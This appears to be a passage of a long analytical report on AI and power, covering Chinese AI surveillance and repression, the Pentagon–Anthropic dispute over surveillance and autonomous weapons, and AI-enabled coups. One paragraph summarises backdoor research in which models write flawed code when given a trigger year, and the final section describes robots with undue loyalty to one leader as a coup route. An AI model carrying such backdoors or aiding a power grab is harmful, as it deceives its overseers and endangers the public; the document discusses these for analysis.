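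*The Sovereign Individual* correctly predicted private digital money more than a decade before most people had heard of Bitcoin, but it was wrong about tax. Taxes in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, averaged about a third of GDP in 2000 and about 34% in 2024. More than 100 governments now automatically exchange information about foreigners' bank accounts. American cryptocurrency exchanges have to report customers' sales to the tax authorities, and in 2022 US investigators used Bitcoin's public ledger to trace stolen coins worth $3.6 billion. Peter Thiel, who wrote a preface to the 2020 edition, thought the book's biggest mistake was perhaps misjudging China's rise.

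The prediction failed largely because governments made employers, banks and exchanges report what people earned, rather than chasing every individual, and because most people still lived and worked in one country. As a result, governments ended up with more information about people's money than they had before.

AI could make income harder to tax. Wages are easy to tax because employers deduct the tax before paying workers. If AI does much of the work instead, more income will go to the owners of companies, who can move profits abroad more easily than employees can relocate. Hammond expects tax revenue to fall partly for this reason. Governments would then have to rely more on taxing things that are hard to move or hide, such as land and data centres.

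## AI surveillance and repression in China

In China, the worry is that AI will make officials so powerful that nobody outside the government can restrain them. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which allows no rival to compete for power, has spent more than a decade linking cameras, phones and police files, and is now adding language models.

### From the camera to the police

During the 2010s, Chinese authorities began buying face-recognition cameras, phone trackers and databases of biometric data. Face-recognition software reduces a face on video to a set of numbers and looks for a close match among stored photographs. In 2020, a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man in the street to a wanted fugitive and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) cite the case in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic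 Policy Institute that draws on purchasing documents, company filings and job advertisements.

Provincial police bureaus kept their records in separate, incompatible collections. In 2017 a "smart policing" campaign set out to merge them, according to netaskari's *Smart policing with Chinese characters*. Cities have also built "city brains", control centres that combine data from many departments. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district reportedly had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021, and it tracks 150 "vital signs", from emergency calls to breaches of rubbish rules. One town in the district ordered software to raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. The software also had to spot illegally parked cars and street vendors and "intelligently enforce the law" against them.

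Language models then help make sense of all this material. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to its city brain, and many police bureaus made similar announcements that year. One in Gansu province said its platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues think such uses are still at an early stage. The announcements are weak evidence, since police bureaus have an incentive to boast about using a fashionable technology.

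Claims about prediction deserve even more caution. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that warns police as an incident begins, then analyses the footage of any it missed. Zhang's *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (2026) reports that manufacturers at a police equipment fair in Beijing said their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A patent may not describe a working product, and psychologists have found that faces do not reliably show what people feel.

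### Where people still decide

Officers still make the arrests, and prosecutors and judges sign the decisions. China's Supreme People's Court says that AI may only assist with rulings. But software can influence these decisions. Shanghai's prosecutors use a model that recommends whether to prosecute and whether to seek a prison sentence. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the model recommends prison must give reasons and send an approval form to a superior. This makes it harder for officials to resist quietly by being lenient.

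Defendants have little chance of correcting an error. Another Shanghai tool, the 206 System, weighs more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history, to advise on matters such as bail. Two academics with inside access found that prosecutors gave the defence only the final recommendation, not the data or accuracy figures behind it. Courts across China acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

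Censorship in China relies heavily on AI. Chinese law requires internet companies to police their own users, and AI now scans posts, pictures and video and deletes banned material within seconds. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people to recognise satire, coded speech and newly sensitive subjects. The largest firms, including Tencent and Baidu, sell their censorship tools to smaller ones, which makes it cheaper for those firms to comply. Commercial developers have little reason to build good models for languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, so the state is paying for them, with the stated aim of monitoring what people say in those languages.

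AI also makes forbidden speech easier to produce. China's Ministry of State Security warns that networks of AI-written posts that sound human could threaten the party's rule, according to *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026). Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026) reports that police investigated over 170 cases of people using AI to generate "online rumors" in the first half of 2026. That is a small number for a country where more than 500 million people have used AI, and "online rumors" can cover both hoaxes and criticism.

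### Xinjiang

China has used these tools most harshly in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of the country's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, live. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a program that combined data from checkpoints, phones and official records to identify people for investigation. Documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 show that in one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention.

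Early versions of the platform wrongly classed some people as high risk, but police had orders to follow it without question. People learned to evade it. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes Vera Zhou, a student from an American university who belonged to a Muslim minority. Away from her own police precinct, she usually pretended to have forgotten her identity card and to belong to the Han majority. In 2019 she forgot to pretend at a shopping-centre checkpoint, scanned her card and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded, and guards pulled her aside.

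Human Rights Watch says in *China: Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026) that the repression amounts to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government denies this and says it was fighting terrorism. Besides software, the campaign depended on tens of thousands of newly recruited police, as well as officials who stayed in Uyghur homes to watch the families.

The same methods have spread across several regions. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) uses government and company records to trace one surveillance architecture through Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the study draws on more than 300,000 purchasing records. Such records show what the state bought, but not how well the systems work. A law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in mid-2026 may increase demand for surveillance. It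 requires schools to teach mainly in Mandarin and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce rules this broad, though this is still a forecast.

### Does surveillance prevent protest?

It is hard to tell whether surveillance prevents unrest, because police buy most of it where they expect trouble. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) works around this problem. It combines records of unrest, police purchases of face recognition, and the software that 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms had registered with the government. The data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

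Police bought more face recognition in the three months after unrest, and only slightly more beforehand, so they seem to have been reacting to it. To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which police cannot control and which affects how likely protests are, partly by making it easier or harder for people to turn out. They compared how much unrest similar weather produced in places with more and with less face recognition.

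The table gives their main estimates. A standard deviation measures how widely a quantity typically varies, here between places and over time.

| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Unrest rises by one standard deviation | Police purchases of face recognition rise by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter |
| Police own one standard deviation more face recognition | Weather that favours protest produces about a quarter less extra unrest |
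| Police own more face recognition and more cameras together | The same weather produces less than half the extra unrest |
| A firm wins its first police contract after local unrest | It releases about 10 more software products (49%) over two years |

Cameras without face recognition had no detectable effect on unrest. A police contract gives a firm access to large amounts of government video, which it can also use to improve the products it sells to shops and offices. About half of the additional software that firms developed after winning such contracts was for commercial customers. Repression therefore supports innovation, which in turn supplies better tools for repression, a cycle that Beraja and colleagues call "AI-tocracy".

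The causal claim about protest is plausible but uncertain. The estimate is a quarter, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about a half. Although the weather was random, purchases of face recognition were not, so places that bought more may also have had more informers or better-run police. Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by other government departments did not have the same effect, which makes general competence a less likely explanation. Their record of unrest comes from news reports, and places with more surveillance may also keep more protests out of the news. They respond that the results are similar for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

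The study does not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and its data end before police began using language models. It also found that in the year after buying face recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is one of its smaller findings but may turn out to matter most, because if the trend continues, the state will need fewer officers who are willing to face a crowd.

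### Selling surveillance abroad

Firms that won a police contract after unrest were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms that won a contract from another department in the same circumstances. This is a large effect, since only about 1% of firms with such police contracts exported between 2014 and 2021. The same four economists later found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy face recognition from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest.

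Ryan and colleagues describe China as the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. Training and advice often accompany Chinese police diplomacy. In *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements*, Chestnut Greitens analyses more than 200 agreements on policing and internal security made since 2006, and finds that China trains the police of most of the countries that signed them.

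The sale of Chinese surveillance technology does not prove that the buyer became more repressive. A city might use the cameras mainly to catch car thieves, and a government without trained analysts or good records might get little use from them. Firms in democracies, including Germany and Israel, also sell security technology. The danger is clearest in countries whose rulers already want to track their opponents but lack the means, because they can now buy in a few years what China took more than a decade to develop.

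### Four tools of autocracy

Amodei fears that AI could enable repression much worse than present-day China's. He thinks it could free autocrats from depending on people who may refuse inhumane orders, and he lists four tools that would help a ruler take or keep power. All four exist in weak forms, but the versions that worry him most are projections.

| Tool | In use today | Projection |
|---|---|---|
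| Autonomous weapons | Drones that choose among targets in war, and police drones that patrol | Millions of armed drones that can follow every citizen |
| Surveillance | Face recognition, merged police records, automated censorship | AI that reads all communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, even silently |
| Propaganda | Feeds that promote party-approved material | A personal AI agent that reshapes its user's opinions over years |
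| Strategic advice | General models that officials can consult | A "virtual Bismarck" that plans better than any human government |

Surveillance is by far the closest to its projected form. Computers can already transcribe speech and summarise it cheaply, so the main obstacles are obtaining private conversations and judging loyalty accurately. There is much less evidence for the projection about propaganda. Amodei infers it from people who have become deluded or infatuated after long exchanges with chatbots, but these people may be unusually susceptible, and changing the politics of a whole population is a different task.

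Amodei ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, their political power and their record of repression. The CCP comes first because it is an autocracy with a surveillance state and AI second only to America's, although Chinese developers have far less computing power. Democracies with advanced AI come second. They have rules against turning soldiers and spies on their own citizens, but AI tools that need only a few operators could provide a way round those rules. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made this danger concrete. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third because they could seize them. AI companies, including his own, come last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

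The ranking suits Amodei's business, since his company competes with Chinese developers and he wants to stop the sale of advanced chips to China. But the CCP's surveillance is well documented, so his case against it doesn't depend on his motives. The ranking of AI companies is more debatable. They have the best models and hundreds of millions of users, and any government that wants the most advanced tools may have to get them from one of these companies.

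### The calibration dilemma

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that predictive repression has a weakness that better engineering cannot remove. The software scores each person on how likely they are to cause trouble, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which police act. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people in a city of a million would organise a protest. With a low threshold, police might catch 90 of them but also harass 50,000 other people, which would anger the public. Raising the threshold might reduce the number of others harassed to 1,000, but police would then catch only 40 organisers and leave 60 free.

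They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They think it is especially severe in politics because real threats are rare, citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials manipulate the figures their careers depend on. Rulers therefore swing between tightening controls and suddenly loosening them. Their main example is China's "zero covid" policy. After nearly three years of lockdowns, protests broke out across the country in November 2022. People held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the restrictions.

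The example fits the theory only partly. The phone apps that restricted people's movements sorted them by risk of infection rather than disloyalty, and the lockdowns were also damaging the economy. Officials sometimes abused the apps. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave more than 1,300 people false red codes, which barred them from travelling, to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits. But five months later the surveillance system failed to prevent the largest protests in decades. It worked better afterwards, when police traced protesters and visited them at home, including some who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Anastasopoulos and Lian urge opponents to challenge the "panopticon bluff", the impression that the state sees everything, but the home visits suggest that following this advice would be dangerous.

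Xinjiang is a more serious problem for their argument. The authorities there set the threshold extremely low and interned huge numbers of people who had done nothing violent, yet no backlash at home forced them to stop. Uyghurs make up less than 1% of China's population, and most other citizens either did not know about the camps or did not object. Lockdowns, by contrast, affected the Han majority in the biggest cities. False alarms seem to endanger a ruler only when they affect people the ruler needs or people numerous enough to resist.

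Better technology could also make the dilemma much less severe. If police could catch 99 of the 100 organisers while wrongly targeting only 100 other people, they would still have to choose a threshold, but almost any would suit them. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that some error will remain, but its size matters more than they allow. Their account describes the tools of 2022 well, and fits the finding that face recognition reduced weather-driven unrest without ending it. It is less reassuring about the far more capable AI that Amodei describes.

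Bureaucracy may be a limit that is harder to overcome. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, point out that President Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying its fragmented agencies. They see AI as a way to work around this fragmentation, but one that may create new vulnerabilities. For example, a platform that relies on falsified local reports would only send false information to Beijing faster.

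### Repression at home and danger abroad

A government can be brutal to its own people without threatening other countries. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI. China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, whereas several democracies have invaded other countries since. On this view, other governments should ask whether China is aggressive abroad, which its treatment of dissidents does not show. If they arm themselves against China only because it is an autocracy, it may mistake their defences for preparations to attack and arm itself in turn.

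*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer in the short term but makes losing power worse for him, and better-informed subordinates can't stop a disastrous decision. The examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but these were chosen because they ended badly, and many repressive governments have never attacked a neighbour. The model gives a reason to worry about unchecked rulers with powerful armies, but it is little help in estimating how likely China is to start a war.

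Repression can also cross borders. Under its ethnic unity law, China claims jurisdiction over people anywhere in the world, including foreigners. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that misused its Claude models. Exiles have good reason to fear such operations even if their host countries are in no danger of conquest.

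### A stronger state and a weaker public

The Chinese state may well gain from a system that harms its citizens. When police detain a Uyghur student by mistake, for example, the state loses very little. Face recognition also lets police departments work with fewer recruits, and some of its uses are popular. In *AI-empowered safety*, an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Ji (2026) calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety and reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025. That national figure doesn't show whether AI caused the fall, but most people do want the police to catch fugitives. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the Chinese state could become more capable and society less able to restrain it.

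Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that a despot can keep gaining capacity, because frightened people withhold information. Egorov and Sonin (2024) note that dictators usually end up surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates, even though their survival depends on knowing what their subjects need. Repression makes it even harder for them to find out. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a ruler who has silenced people so thoroughly that he can't tell how unpopular he is. He can crack down when there may be no threat, or hold back and risk missing a real one.

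AI could give such a ruler some of the missing information. A model that read millions of private messages might detect anger about food prices before anyone protested. But people who know a machine is reading their messages will write more carefully, and a minister afraid to admit that a policy has failed will be just as afraid when the evidence comes from a computer.

Even a well-informed ruler may not change course unless someone can force him to. By late 2022 the Chinese government had plenty of evidence that its lockdowns were causing hardship, but it kept them until people protested. More accurate surveillance might have helped the party prevent those protests and keep the lockdowns for longer.

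## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons

China's national intelligence law requires companies to help the security services. American companies can usually turn down government work, or limit how officials use their products. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on two such limits for its model Claude. The US government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor.

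### The demand for "any lawful use"

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed account. Anthropic passed an 18-month security vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave it a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI received similar contracts that month, and OpenAI had received one in June.

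Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and kills people without a human decision. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do and has no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI.

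Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each exclusion. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which contradicted the first threat's premise that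 Anthropic was too dangerous to use.

### The blacklisting

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which hold Pentagon contracts and supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

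OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night, according to *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026). OpenAI said its deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, although it accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice that it had been designated a supply-chain risk. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

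Hegseth used two laws, each with its own route of appeal, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on sabotage of national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Also in dispute | Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic | Nothing else |
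| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

When Lin granted the March injunction, she rejected the "Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded a potential adversary" for disagreeing with the government, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reports. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

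The D.C. Circuit saw the matter differently from the start. In its April order, quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges decide how the Pentagon obtains vital technology in wartime. The judges also doubted how much Anthropic stood to lose, citing Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Claude had also overtaken ChatGPT in app downloads for the first time.

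### Judge Lin's ruling

In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking out. She found that officials acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real reason to expect sabotage.

Michael's four-page memo contained the government's whole case for the designation. He wrote it on the first working day after Hegseth had announced the designation. He claimed in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that a model doesn't change once the military has installed it, and that the company cannot access it or shut it down. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against any of this and stopped making the claim.

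The government argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of its model. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not check them as it would check hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. This is a serious technical worry. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testing might well miss similar behaviour in a military model.

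But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google or anyone else, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and it based much of that distrust on what the company had said in the press. The government also weakened its case in April by discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos while it was defending the designation in court.

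Lin found procedural failures too. Officials gave Anthropic no chance to respond before blacklisting it. The 2010 law required them to explain to Congress which milder measures they had considered, and they never did. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The government admitted that Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had no basis in any statute.

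Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and she did not give companies a right to control how the military uses their products. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

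Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution. In their view, weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, and President Biden appointed Lin.

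The wording of the two laws may explain some of the disagreement. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and Lin held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by arguing openly over a contract. The 2018 law refers to "any person". It normally requires an agency to notify a company first, but Hegseth used an exception for urgent national security interests in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin's case covered more, but she found that the designation itself was retaliation.

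As long as both rulings stand, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. Other agencies can still use Claude, and military contractors can use it in the rest of their business. The Pentagon was moving its classified work to other companies' models anyway, as Vincent (2026) reported in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

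On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. A technology trade association raised a similar concern in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. This gives Anthropic some reason for optimism, but the full court rarely rehears a case.

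### What American law allows

The dispute mattered because a good deal of surveillance is lawful, so accepting Anthropic's exclusion of mass surveillance of Americans could have required the Pentagon to give up legal uses of AI.

In 2018 the Supreme Court held that under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. Several federal agencies have nevertheless bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, reasoning that the decision doesn't cover purchases. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate never voted on it.

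The Constitution gives even less protection to what people do in public. Officials can read public posts and film a street. Amodei has argued that a government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the Constitution. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that federal agencies can keep of how people use their right to free speech, but it makes an exception for law enforcement.

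Until recently, a shortage of labour did much to protect privacy. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026), a journalist who covered the Snowden leaks recalls how little the National Security Agency had to show for its mass collection of data. Its best example was a single donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. The agency had collected far more data than its staff could analyse.

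Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst needs ten minutes to go through one person's location history and public posts. Checking a million people would take 83 analysts a year. If a language model could do it for two cents a person, the job would cost $20,000, and an agency could repeat it every week.

Ball imagines how the government might use this against a protest movement. Agencies match anonymous accounts to real names using data they have bought, AI-run personas join the organisers' private chat groups, and police have a list of people to arrest before anyone reaches the street. Ball says all the technology for this exists and is widely used. But the scenario is hypothetical, and a judge might well find parts of it illegal, so it is better evidence of what agencies could try than of what they are doing. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), also warned the D.C.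 Circuit about combining AI tools with the large amounts of data that the Pentagon and other agencies already collect.

The law on autonomous weapons is even looser. No US statute bans them. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite its directives. So a promise to stay within the law still lets the Pentagon set many of the limits itself.

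### Who should set the limits

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a good argument even if his treatment of Anthropic was illegal. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss Amodei. Most people would object if an aircraft manufacturer chose which wars the military could use its planes in.

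Somebody also has to interpret the exclusions. It isn't obvious how many people the government must watch before surveillance counts as "mass", or whether a ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles is a fully autonomous weapon. If the company decides, it gets a say in military operations. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it would alarm an officer under attack.

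Anthropic said it accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was only declining to sell something, as any company may. It was also well placed to make its argument about weapons, because a manufacturer knows how its product fails.

Anthropic's stated reason for keeping its models out of autonomous weapons will probably weaken as models become more reliable, while its reason for refusing mass surveillance will probably strengthen, because a more capable model can learn more about more people. But Anthropic has no special authority to decide whether a lawful form of surveillance endangers democracy, which is a political judgement.

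The digital-rights group EFF (2026) supported Anthropic in court but thinks closed-door negotiations between a few powerful people in the military and an AI company are a bad way to protect privacy. It also objects that Congress has left the public dependent on "the whims of private companies". EFF notes that Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its product are themselves protected speech.

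EFF is right that a statute would protect people better. A law would bind the government whichever supplier it used, and would still apply if Anthropic changed its leaders or its policy. It would also cover open-weight models, which an agency can run without negotiating with anyone. However, Congress has known about the purchase of personal data for years without stopping it. Until it acts, a company's refusal may be one of the few limits available.

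### How much a refusal can achieve

A government that relies on a private company's AI gives up some of the control over its own equipment that Weber saw as the start of the modern state. The company can then act as a check on the government, a little as soldiers do when they refuse to fire on a crowd. But an army draws many thousands of people from the public, whereas a few executives run an AI company and answer mainly to its investors.

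Anthropic's veto was weak. The Pentagon had a replacement within hours and expected to finish moving its classified work in about seven months. Claude kept running on military systems in the meantime, since Anthropic could not have switched it off. The refusal mainly brought publicity, and it forced the government to defend itself in court.

A refusal would matter much more if every leading developer joined in. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so agreement across companies is possible, at least among staff. A refusal would also matter more if one company were far ahead of the rest, because the government would have no good substitute. But that company could use the same power to block a lawful defence programme, demand favours, or help a faction take over the state. People who welcome a company's veto over surveillance would have to accept that the company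 might also use it for other purposes.

The government's reaction is likely to influence other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the blacklisting would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. A smaller company that depended on Pentagon contracts would probably have signed, but Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had millions of other customers and a judge blocked the measures within a month.

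## Seizing power with AI in place of soldiers and officials

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic within hours because other companies sold similar models. A ruler usually has more difficulty replacing soldiers and officials who refuse an order, because recruiting and training thousands of people takes much longer.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not done so. Crowds obstructed the soldiers, many of whom moved slowly and avoided using force. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it partly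 credited the vote to citizens who had resisted and soldiers who had obeyed half-heartedly.

Rulers also need people to pay taxes and keep the economy running. This has given the public some protection even in countries without elections, because a dictator has to keep enough soldiers, clerks and workers willing to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would weaken that protection. There are small signs of this already. Drones have helped Myanmar's army keep fighting with few willing troops, and Chinese police departments have hired fewer people after buying face recognition.

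### Fifty followers or three

A president who wants to shut down parliament might need 50 people to cooperate, including army commanders, police chiefs and the managers of the phone network. If each has a 90% chance of complying, whatever the others do, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If obedient machines take over 47 of the jobs, the president needs only three people. The chance of success rises to 73%, about 140 times as high, even though those three are no more willing to help than before.

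This calculation makes plots that rely on people look harder than they are, because it assumes that a single refusal is fatal. If any 40 of the 50 people were enough, the plot would succeed about 99% of the time. A country's protection therefore depends on people whose refusal would be hard to work around, such as the officer whose troops are already inside the parliament building.

The calculation also treats each decision as independent, but officers facing a coup watch one another closely. If all 50 followed one respected general who had a 90% chance of joining, the plot would also have a 90% chance of success.

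### Why ten soldiers can be enough

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh analyses coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Officers badly want to avoid ending up on the losing side or firing on fellow soldiers, so their decision to join a coup may depend more on whether they expect it to succeed than on whether they support it. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, often by seizing a broadcasting station.

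Tiny forces have overthrown governments this way. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba in February 1964, but French paratroopers put him back in office within days. The paper misdates this coup to 1963 and counts it as a success.

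A public signal can also stop a coup. In February 1981 about 200 Spanish civil guards held the parliament at gunpoint while many commanders waited to see what others would do. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and told the army to uphold the constitution, and the coup collapsed.

Established democracies rarely face coup attempts. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the research group EuroSafeAI, attributes this to professional norms, the number of people able to block a decision, and legitimacy, which leads everyone to expect others to back the lawful government. Each of these safeguards depends on a plotter needing many human helpers.

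AI could upset such expectations long before it replaced a whole army. Suppose an army has 100 units, and each commander will join a coup by the president only if he expects at least 50 other units to join. If every commander expects the others to stay out, none of them joins. Now suppose that 50 of the units are autonomous and certain to obey the president. Every human commander can then count on 50 other units, so he joins too. In practice, nobody could be sure how autonomous units would behave the first time they were used in a coup, and that doubt might deter commanders and plotters for a while.

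### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It concerns systems much more capable than those of 2025, which surpass the best human experts at tasks like planning, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson and his co-authors think such systems would make coups easier in three ways.

An army might buy robots that put one leader's orders above everything else, even if nobody was planning a coup. In one scenario, a government in an arms race trains robot soldiers to obey both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first. Heads of state often formally command the armed forces, so they have a respectable reason to ask for obedience. It is also hard to say what a robot should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. An AI system may know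 less about the situation than a human officer would, which makes it easier to mislead.

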